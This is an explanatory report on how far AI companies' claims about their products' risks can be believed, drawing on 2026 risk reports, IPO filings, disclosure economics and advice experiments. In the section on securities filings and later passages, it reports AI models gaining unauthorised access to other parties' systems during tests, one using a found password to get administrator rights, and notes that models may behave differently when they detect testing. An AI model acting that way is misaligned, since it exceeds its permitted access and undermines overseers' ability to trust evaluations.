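# The credibility of technology companies' claims about the risks of their own products

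## What companies say about the risks of their products, and what would make it credible

Much of what the public hears about the dangers of a new technology comes from the company that sells it. The developer runs the first tests, keeps the incident logs and chooses what to publish, so regulators, journalists and customers usually start with its account. AI companies have supplied most of the public detail about the technology and its risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. In this report, a self-reported risk claim is a company's own statement about how dangerous or safe its product is.

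Companies have an obvious reason to play down the risks of their products, since calling a product safe helps sell it and gives regulators less reason to step in. But many critics of the AI industry don't accept that a warning is more credible because it seems to cut against the company's interest. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the two leading American AI developers published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public, all within a fortnight. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. It also reported that Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, thought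 the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public that had turned against AI. That spring, the Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* had argued instead that fear sells the product, and that speakers who admit a weakness persuade educated or sceptical audiences better than speakers who hide it.

These critics disagree about whom the warnings are meant to fool (legislators, an angry public, or customers and investors), and a company's motive for giving a warning is not evidence that the warning is false. But their criticism means that readers can't simply doubt a company's reassurances and believe its warnings.

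### Reassurance, warning, restraint and silence

A *reassurance* is a claim that a risk is low or under control. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings as "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the previous rating had been "very low", so a company can offer a reassurance about a risk even as it raises its estimate of that risk.

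A *warning* is a company's claim that its product is, or may become, dangerous. In October, ten weeks after the August rating, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The two statements are compatible because the rating covered models that Anthropic already had, while the warning included more capable systems that it or others might build.

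*Restraint* means delaying, limiting or cancelling a product for stated safety reasons. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, slowed the release of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic also had an unreleased model that August, which it called Model 2, but Axios quoted the company describing it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell. Whatever its effect on safety, keeping Model 2 in-house was not restraint, because the reason Anthropic gave was not about safety.

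*Silence* is everything a company leaves unsaid, declines to answer or blacks out. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Greg Casar lists questions about security incidents that he thought the company had not fully answered, including whether there had been any beyond the three under discussion. A company can also have a respectable reason for silence. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions occurred and whether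 its findings depended on them, so readers of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can at least tell that evidence was removed and whether the findings rest on it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, also examines leading models before their public release.

### Where the claims appear

The place where a company makes a claim affects what the claim is worth, because different documents expose the company to different penalties.

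AI developers usually publish a *system card* (or model card) with each model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A *risk report* is a periodic argument, with evidence, about how much risk the developer's models pose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR. The format has since grown, and the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, in graded language that runs from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The chapter is hard to read, but sceptics can challenge its individual steps, which they can't do with a bare claim that the models are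 safe.

Anthropic posted a notice about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, in which it promised more thorough monitoring and a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour. A company has less room to misstate what happened in an incident notice, because an outsider whose computers a model entered may be able to contradict it.

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the risks to investors in its securities filings, and Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October 2026 filing to them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared Anthropic's risk section, at about 69,800 words, with Meta's, at 15,600. Length alone proves little, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, noted in CBS News'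 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shareholders can sue over a danger that the company knew of and left out, but rarely over one that it listed and that never came, so companies have much more reason to avoid omitting risks than to avoid exaggerating them. In a filing, a general statement that AI "could" do terrible things therefore deserves less weight than an admission of a particular event. Mills found some of these admissions in Anthropic's filing, which disclosed that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them had used a discovered password to obtain administrator rights.

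Executives' statements are the loosest form of company claim about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a number that nobody can check in advance. He has also made forecasts with dates, which can be at least partly checked once those dates pass. In September 2026, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he warned that AI might be able, within six to twelve months, to direct a mass of agents in seizing control of the whole internet.

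### What the claims can get wrong

A company's claim about risk can concern what its product can do, how the product tends to behave, how well the safeguards work, or how much risk remains after accounting for all three. The company may be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Capability is the most measurable of these, but even capability tests can stop being informative as models improve. Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Behaviour is harder to measure, since a model that behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere. Claims about safeguards can be wrong simply because the safeguards are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention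 to the same report's disclosure that, for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on a large body of contractors' conversations. Even a sincere claim during those months that the filters covered all use of the models would have been false.

The overall risk is a conclusion from the other three, but it can be correct even if one of them is wrong, so a reader who asks only whether the company was right could miss the mistake. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

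### Lies, omissions, errors and ignorance

A company can make a false or misleading claim without lying. It lies when it states what it believes to be false. In selective disclosure, it publishes only the facts that favour it. In an honest error, it has reasonable grounds for believing something that is wrong. In plain ignorance, it has no good grounds for thinking the claim true or false but speaks as if it did.

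The AI researcher Lawrence Chan gave examples from an earlier generation of models in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). At GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI reported that it scored 88.7% on a standard knowledge test. The score was accurate, but OpenAI had let GPT-4o reason step by step and compared it with rival models that had answered without that help. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic had compared its Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4, although OpenAI had improved GPT-4 since. This looks like an honest error, and Chan did not think it unreasonable, because outsiders struggle to keep track of a competitor's quiet updates.

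Chan's most relevant example is harder to judge. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and split the task into five stages from first idea to release. Experts with the model did better than those without it at all five stages, and students did better at three. OpenAI's researchers then applied a statistical correction designed for five separate hypotheses, which made the threshold for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that the stages belong to a single task, and that the combined improvement for experts was significant. The published result doesn't show whether the researchers chose the correction in good faith or because they wanted a reassuring answer.

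Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is misleading them or is itself mistaken. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had broken into other people's systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that the company later walked the letter back. Only people with access to what Anthropic knew at the time could say whether the letter was spin or an explanation offered too early. The distinction matters for remedies, since penalties for fraud may deter a company from lying but will not help one that does not understand its own model.

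### Credibility as a likelihood ratio

An outsider can often judge a claim without knowing the motive behind it. Throughout this subject, a claim's credibility means its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more likely a company is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader thinks, before hearing from the company, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 45% of the time if it were not, perhaps because warnings attract attention. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the company would warn about 90 of them. It would also warn about 405 of the 900 harmless models. Only 90 of the 495 warnings would be correct, so a warning raises the reader's probability from 10% to about 18%.

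Cut the rate of false alarms to 9% and the company warns about only 81 harmless models. Now 90 of 171 warnings are correct, and the same words from the same company lift the probability to about 53%. The likelihood ratio has gone from 2 to 10. In odds form the rule is short:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The starting odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9 in one case and 10 to 9 in the other.

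Marcus and Sacks are in effect saying that the false-alarm rate is high, meaning that AI companies would talk this way whether or not their models were dangerous. Even if they are right, a warning is still some evidence of danger as long as companies are more likely to give one when the danger is real. The absence of a warning is also evidence. With the 45% false-alarm rate, the company stays quiet about 10 dangerous models and 495 harmless ones, so a reader who sees no warning should lower the probability of danger to about 2%. That holds only if the company nearly always warns when it should, which is a generous assumption.

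A company's reassurance is evidence of safety only if the company would be less likely to give it about a dangerous product. If a company would call its product safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous, its reassurance lowers the probability of danger from 10% to just under 9%. A company that cannot tell whether its product is dangerous will say the same thing in both cases, so its statement provides no evidence, even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

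All these percentages are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the true ones. A cost to the speaker, or the chance that someone will check the claim, can change them. *Cheap talk* is a statement that costs the speaker nothing and that nobody can check. A *costly signal* is an act that would be too expensive for someone whose claim was false. In October 2026, Amodei answered critics by listing costly things Anthropic had done, including delaying Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz grants that these acts cost the company a great deal, and he also relays Amodei's own remark that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

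A company's claims can be checked without judging its motives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more cannot earn trust by itself, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose *third-party audits*, in which an outside body checks a company's claims using non-public information. They grade these audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must take on the company's word. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

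### The techlash

Readers also bring their own opinion of the speaker. Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) defines *techlash* as a "strong and widespread negative reaction" to the rising power of big technology firms. The word seems to come from the title of a November 2013 article in The Economist, in which Adrian Wooldridge predicted that the tech elite would "join bankers and oilmen in public demonology" (quoted in The Living Library's *Techlash*). His prediction had come true by 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal revealed that political campaigns had used data harvested from millions of Facebook users, and Oxford Languages shortlisted the word. In the terms of the worked example, a hostile reader assigns the company higher rates of false alarms and false reassurance, which the industry's record sometimes justifies. But if a reader counts every act against the company,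 treating the release of a model as reckless and the decision to hold it back, as OpenAI first did with GPT-2 in 2019, as a bid for publicity, they can't learn anything from either choice.

### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can establish when a self-interested report carries information, but only for the idealised speakers in its models. Experiments measure how real people behave when given the role of seller, adviser or auditor, usually for small stakes. Companies' internal records, when courts or leaks make them available, are the best way to tell a lie from an honest error, because they show what people inside knew when the company spoke. These records come disproportionately from companies that somebody had reason to sue, so we cannot use them to estimate how common such lies are.

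Researchers can count what developers leave out of published safety reports, but a complete report may still be wrong. Outside reviewers and testers can check whether particular claims are accurate, but only within the access the company grants. Case reports of products held back show how restraint looked at the time and what happened afterwards. Surveys measure whom the public believes, not whether that trust is deserved. The law determines what a regulator can demand when a company's word is not enough.

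## Theory: when a self-interested report can be believed

A company that knows how dangerous its product is may still tell outsiders something useful, even if admitting the danger would lose it money. Economists have studied self-interested reports since the 1970s, mostly those of sellers and job applicants. How much a listener can learn from such a report depends mainly on whether anyone can check it and on what the speaker gives up by making it.

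### Free statements

Cheap talk, meaning claims that are free to make and impossible to check, can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who must act on it, where the two want somewhat different actions. In the model, the speaker in effect reveals only which range the truth falls in. The ranges become fewer and wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

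Suppose a product's risk can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the risk, so a product at 60 should get restrictions of 60. The company also wants riskier products to face tighter restrictions, because accidents hurt it too, but it always wants them 10 points lower than the regulator does. If the regulator believed every report, a company at 60 would report 50 and get the restrictions it wanted. The regulator would learn to add 10 to every report, the company would take off another 10, and soon the regulator could no longer infer the risk from the reported number.

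The company can still credibly use two words, "low" for a risk of up to 70 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator answers each word with the middle of its range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A company whose risk is exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either answer, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Every company below 70 prefers to say "low" and every company above 70 prefers "high", so none has a reason to lie. If the two sides are 5 points apart, three words can be credible, with boundaries at about 53 and 87, and a gap of 1 point allows seven. With a gap of 20 points, "low" covers everything up to 90. At 25 points or more, no word carries any information.

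In this example, "low" covers a much wider range of risk than "high". A company that wants lenient treatment will call a product at 65 low-risk, and a regulator who understands the company's interest will not feel deceived. "High" is rarer and more informative. If the company instead wanted to look 10 points more dangerous than it is, "high" would cover everything above 30, and "low" would be the rarer, more informative word. A listener who doesn't know whether the company wants to look safer or more dangerous can't tell which word to discount.

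According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same thing, and convey nothing when their interests are directly opposed. Such statements would also convey nothing if they came from a company that wanted the lightest possible rules regardless of its product's danger, because it would always say whatever brought the lightest rules. A developer's statements of this kind about risk are therefore informative only if it has its own stake in the listener judging the risk correctly. Even then, if regulators treat every company statement as noise, companies have no reason to choose their words carefully, and their statements will in fact be uninformative.

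Most risk claims are not quite cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, information that the speaker can withhold but not falsify. A securities filing is closer to the second end than an executive's guess about the next decade, because a false statement in a filing can bring a lawsuit.

### Silence when claims can be checked

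When a company can prove what it says, outsiders can learn even from what it leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can hide facts but not invent them. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is bad for his product. Economists call the process that leads to this assumption *unravelling*.

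Suppose each firm's product has a risk of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. Each firm knows its own number and can prove it at no cost, and buyers prefer low numbers. If no firm publishes at first, buyers assume the average, 3, for every firm, so firms at 1 and 2 do better by publishing. A silent firm must then be at 3, 4 or 5, so buyers assume 4, and firms at 3 gain by publishing. That leaves only firms at 4 and 5 silent, so buyers assume 4.5, and firms at 4 publish as well. Only firms at 5 stay silent, so buyers can work out every firm's risk even though no law requires firms to publish it.

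This argument holds only if buyers are suspicious enough to follow each step, an assumption economists have tested in laboratory experiments. Buyers must also be sure that a silent firm has a result to hide.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms can keep bad evidence to themselves when outsiders aren't sure they have any. Suppose half of all firms have no evidence about their own risk, and cannot prove that they have none. Of 100 firms, 50 are silent because they have nothing to publish, and their average risk is 3. Another 20 know that they are at 4 or 5. If those 20 stay silent too, the average risk of the 70 silent firms is (50 × 3 + 20 × 4.5) / 70, or about 3.4. A firm at 4 would only hurt itself by publishing, while a firm at 3 still gains a little, so the unravelling stops there. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010)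 explains that firms with bad results can hide among firms that have none. Buyers then think the firms without evidence are slightly riskier, on average, than they are.

When fewer firms lack evidence, fewer of the others can hide bad results by staying silent. If only 10 firms in 100 have no evidence, buyers rate a silent firm at about 4.3, so the firm at 4 publishes. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from knowing that a test took place. A regulator that had a complete list of a company's tests, but no results, could treat each unpublished result as bad news.

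Public benchmarks for AI models come close to the original, unravelling case. Chan noticed that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o gave results on only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the rest. OpenAI would have struggled to claim that it didn't know the other scores, because running a public benchmark is cheap for a company of its size. Outsiders could also run the missing benchmarks themselves. By contrast, if a company runs an internal test of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, outsiders may never learn that the test took place.

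A firm that has no evidence about its product's risks would like to prove that it has none. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because a private auditor has no way of discovering whether the firm is hiding a bad result. A state has better tools for finding out, such as subpoenas and testimony under oath.

### Choosing not to know

A firm may prefer not to run a test if a bad result could hurt it. Joseph Farrell (1986) and Steven Shavell (1994) both observed that firms have more reason to investigate their products when the law lets them keep the results private. A duty to disclose can therefore reduce what the public learns, because firms investigate less.

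For example, suppose the firm selling the five-point product earns $100m, minus $10m for every point of risk that buyers attribute to the product. Under a duty to disclose that the state can enforce, buyers believe that a firm that publishes nothing has run no test. They assume a risk of 3, and the firm earns $70m. A firm that does test has to publish the result and will earn between $50m and $90m. This also averages $70m, so the firm can expect no financial gain from testing.

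Without the duty, and with half of all firms untested as before, buyers suspect every silent firm and assume 3.4, so an untested firm earns only about $65.7m. A firm that tests can publish a 1, 2 or 3 and withhold a 4 or 5, and it earns about $74.3m on average, so the test is worth roughly $8.6m. Half of that comes from escaping suspicion and half from being able to hide bad news. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing is worth something even under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but it is always worth less than without the duty.

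They conclude that either system can be better for society, and they couldn't find a simple rule for telling which. For AI, the case for voluntary disclosure looks weaker than their general result suggests. Its advantage in their model comes entirely from extra tests that reveal a product is safer than buyers feared, so more of them buy it. Firms keep unfavourable results hidden, so voluntary disclosure serves the public poorly if people mainly want tests to warn them of a rare disaster. However, firms in the model can't repair a product after a test reveals a fault, whereas an AI developer can add safeguards when it finds a dangerous ability. A test may therefore protect the public even if the developer tells nobody about it.

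A government that could dictate testing as well as publication would avoid the problem. Polinsky and Shavell note that governments do this to a limited extent, and imperfectly. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for resistance to 30 minutes of flame but not for toxic smoke. Bicycles change slowly, but anyone writing a similar list of required tests for AI models would have to anticipate abilities that no model yet has.

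Liability can also restore the motive to test. If a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, buyers can stop worrying about the risk and the firm has its own reason to measure it. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect in the model. In practice, this works only for harms that a court can trace to the firm and that the firm can afford to pay for. Ordinary negligence law is less help because a firm that takes the care the law requires isn't liable, and its buyers still bear the harm.

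### Restraint as a costly signal

Actions can be informative even when words aren't. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how employers, who can't see an applicant's ability, might infer it from a degree. Able people find studying easier, so a given pay rise can be worth the effort to them but not to others. In that case the degree shows employers who is able, even if it teaches nothing useful.

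Restraint could work the same way. Suppose that a company with a dangerous product would lose only $100m by holding it back, because lawsuits and recalls would have offset some of the revenue from a launch. A company with a safe product that held it back to look responsible would lose $300m. If the reputational gain from holding back is worth $200m, the first company gains $100m overall and the second loses $100m. Only the first has a reason to hold back, so the public can infer that a withheld product is dangerous.

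If the gain rises to $400m, the bluffer also profits from holding back, so restraint no longer distinguishes the two companies. With a gain below $100m, neither company has a reputational reason to hold back. The signal also fails if the bluffer's product wasn't ready anyway, because waiting might then cost the bluffer only $50m, and the original gain of $200m would make the bluff worthwhile.

A sceptical public would reward restraint less as bluffs became more common. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 have dangerous products and that the gain from holding back is $400m multiplied by the share of cases that are genuine. Bluffers with finished products lose $300m by waiting, so they join in only until that share falls to three-quarters. At that point there are ten genuine cases and three or four bluffs, and seeing a company hold back still raises the probability that its product is dangerous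 from 10% to 75%. But if the bluffers' products aren't ready and waiting costs them only $50m, they keep joining until more than three-quarters of the cases are bluffs. The gain is then below $100m, so the companies with dangerous products would lose money by holding back, and they launch. That leaves only bluffs, which the public has no reason to reward, and soon no company holds back for the sake of its reputation. The two outcomes differ only because of what waiting costs the bluffers, so an outsider interpreting a delay should ask what it would have cost a company with a safe product.

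AI models pose a further difficulty. Holding back a product is a credible signal of danger only if it costs less for the company whose product is dangerous, but the abilities that make an AI model dangerous are often the ones customers would pay for. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is valuable to people who defend software as well as to criminals. Holding it back might cost $300m, while holding back a mediocre model might cost $50m. Any reward large enough to persuade the company with the dangerous model would then also persuade the company with the mediocre one, so outsiders need evidence about the model itself, such as whether selected customers were already using it.

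A company can also back a reassurance with money. A warranty costs a company far more if its product is dangerous than if it is safe, so offering one is evidence of safety. A warranty stops being good evidence when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

### *Decoding Intentions* and the dispute at OpenAI

In October 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, which applied the idea of costly signals to governments and companies working on AI. The paper, which Helen Toner co-wrote, borrowed its vocabulary from the study of international relations, where the problem, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, is that wars can start because one side can't send a signal that the other will believe.

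They described four ways to make a signal costly. A company ties its hands when it publicly commits to something, such as testing its models, and would be embarrassed to back out. It sinks costs when it pays at the start, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. It takes on installment costs when it commits to paying later, for example for continuing verification of its systems. It takes on reducible costs when it pays at the start but can earn the money back over time, as with an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

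CSET defined a costly signal as one whose sender will suffer a loss if it fails to follow through. This definition is looser than Spence's condition. Even if breaking a promise would harm a company, outsiders learn little from the promise if the company expects nobody to notice the breach.

The report compared OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card that researchers found useful. But Toner and her co-authors thought the card had done little to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had launched ChatGPT four months earlier and competitors had hurried to respond. Google had set up a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. According to Orland (2023), the report described this as a deliberate decision to avoid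 "stoking the flames of AI hype". Toner and her co-authors counted Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost.

It is less clear that Anthropic expected the delay to cost much. *Decoding Intentions* notes that OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous research preview. If OpenAI didn't foresee what a chatbot would be worth, Anthropic may not have either, and a sacrifice shows commitment only to the extent that the company knew it was making one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns more generally that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

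*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises other difficulties, including how easily a developer can fake a signal and how a signal's meaning changes once people reward it. System cards are a plausible example of that change. A detailed system card set a developer apart in early 2023, but most developers now publish them, so having one does little to distinguish a developer.

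Toner was also a director of OpenAI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained in an email that the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company (Futurism, citing The New York Times). According to The New Yorker's account, relayed in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then spoke to directors one by one about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting the idea. Altman admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not to manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him that November, but he was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. In 2024 she accused him of lying to other directors to push her out (Fortune, 2024).

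People still disagree about how much the report had to do with it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), thought the report was a pretext, since removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority to choose new directors. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Toner said that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, had led to the dismissal, rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The judge dismissed Musk's claims after the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but Musk was suing over OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

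Toner also told the court that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. If a director learned of the product that way, the outsiders whom *Decoding Intentions* was meant to help were unlikely to know enough about a launch or a delay to judge what the company had given up.

### Statements against interest

Lawyers have long used a related idea. American courts generally exclude second-hand reports of what an absent person said, because nobody can cross-examine that person. But the federal rules of evidence make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. By that reasoning, a company's warnings about its own product deserve more belief than its reassurances.

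A statement against the speaker's interest is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for such statements covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, since people who tell the truth about one thing may lie about another. A company's warning can likewise mix admissions with self-promotion. "Our model broke into someone else's computers" is an admission, while "Our model is more powerful than anything on the market, and we alone take that seriously" is closer to an advertisement, even if both are presented as statements about risk.

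The idea works best when the speaker has only one audience, as when a debtor admits to his creditor that he owes money. An AI company's warning reaches several. It may lead regulators to restrict the company and may frighten off customers, but it may also attract researchers who prefer an employer that worries about safety and investors who take danger as proof of power. Marcus made the point about investors in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noting that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called a model too dangerous to release.

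Suppose that a warning costs a company $100m through stricter rules and $50m in lost customers, but brings in $200m from investors. The company gains $50m overall, and would do so even if the warning were false, but someone watching only the regulators would think it was speaking against its own interest. The costs could easily exceed the money from investors instead, and outsiders rarely know the figures. In 1987 Robert Gertner, Robert Gibbons and David Scharfstein studied a version of this problem in which a firm's signal reaches the capital market and the product market at the same time.

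Addressing several audiences at once can also keep a company honest. A company might want to exaggerate the danger to investors and play it down to regulators, but it can't do both in the same public document. If the two temptations are about equally strong, they cancel out, and the company has little reason to distort the truth in either direction. Private briefings remove that protection because the company can tell each audience something different. A claim a company makes in the same words to everyone is therefore more credible than one it makes to a single audience, and any difference between what it tells different audiences is informative.

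Some admissions look bad to everybody, such as Anthropic's admission that bioweapon filters had not been running. That admission doesn't make the models sound more powerful, and it is hard to think of an investor, customer, recruit or regulator who would admire the company for the lapse, though some may have admired the candour. A company can much more easily use a general warning that future AI could end civilisation to its advantage.

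### Where AI doesn't fit the models

In these models, the speaker usually knows the truth or can learn it by paying for a test. AI developers often can't, because a company may run every test it has and still not know how its model will behave among millions of users or what abilities someone will later find in it. AI is therefore closer to the example in which half of all firms have no evidence than to the one in which a tenth have none. This makes silence from an AI developer weak evidence of bad news, unless outsiders know that it ran a particular test.

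It can also be hard to prove how risky a product is. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm can do this credibly, for example by having a reputable independent body attest to its test results. Such a body can confirm that an AI developer ran a test and got a certain score, but it can't so easily confirm that the score measures the danger, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A company could therefore publish only accurate, verified results and still give a false impression of how safe its product is.

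Unravelling also relies on buyers to punish silence, which they do because the product could hurt them. A firm that buys an AI coding tool bears very little of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. It may not care whether the developer has published anything about that risk, in which case a developer with good results gains few sales by publishing them. Pressure to disclose such risks has to come from others, such as regulators, insurers or the developer's own staff.

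Reputation fills some of these gaps in ordinary markets, because people stop believing a company they have repeatedly caught making false claims. This works well for claims that outsiders can test within days of a launch, such as benchmark scores, but badly for claims about rare disasters. If a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% when the true figure is 10%, it still has a better than even chance of going six years without one, and its record will look fine throughout.

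## Experiments on disclosure, conflicts of interest and paid auditors

Unravelling works only if people are suspicious of silence, and in experiments many of them aren't suspicious enough.

### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested disclosure with a simple game. A sender has a number and chooses whether to reveal it to a receiver, who has to act on the number or on the sender's silence. The sender does better if the receiver thinks the number is good.

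Senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, because hiding the bad ones worked. How much they hid depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting when a sender stayed silent, as both their actions and their stated beliefs showed.

Feedback can restart the unravelling. In the earlier five-point example, suppose buyers assume a silent firm's product has a risk of only 3.5, so firms at 4 and 5 stay silent. If buyers learned after each purchase that silent firms average 4.5, they would raise their estimate above 4, and the firms at 4 would then publish.

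People who follow AI benchmarks get this kind of feedback, but hardly anyone gets it about a company's internal tests for dangerous behaviour, so the public has little chance to learn how suspicious to be when a company doesn't publish a result. The public may not even know that a result exists, whereas the receivers in the game knew that the sender had a number to hide.

### Telling people about a conflict of interest

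Governments and professions often respond to biased advice by requiring advisers to disclose their interests. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found disclosure in virtually every policy meant to limit the damage from conflicts of interest. Disclosure is meant to let people discount the advice by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported an experiment in which disclosure made matters worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes it in detail. The researchers assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter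 passed to an estimator.

Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimators guessed accurately, and they disclosed this in their reports. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Advisers in one of these groups had to disclose this incentive in large bold type directly under their suggestion, while estimators in the other group were not told about it.

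| Average per jar | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict gave estimates about $3.30 above what they privately believed. With disclosure, the exaggeration rose to about $7.10. Estimators who knew of the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, although that difference could be due to chance. But the advisers' suggestions had risen by $4, so the adjustment was too small to offset the extra exaggeration. The estimators' errors grew by about $1.50, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Their earnings also fell,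 but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. They may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect he calls moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, followed up both explanations in further experiments.

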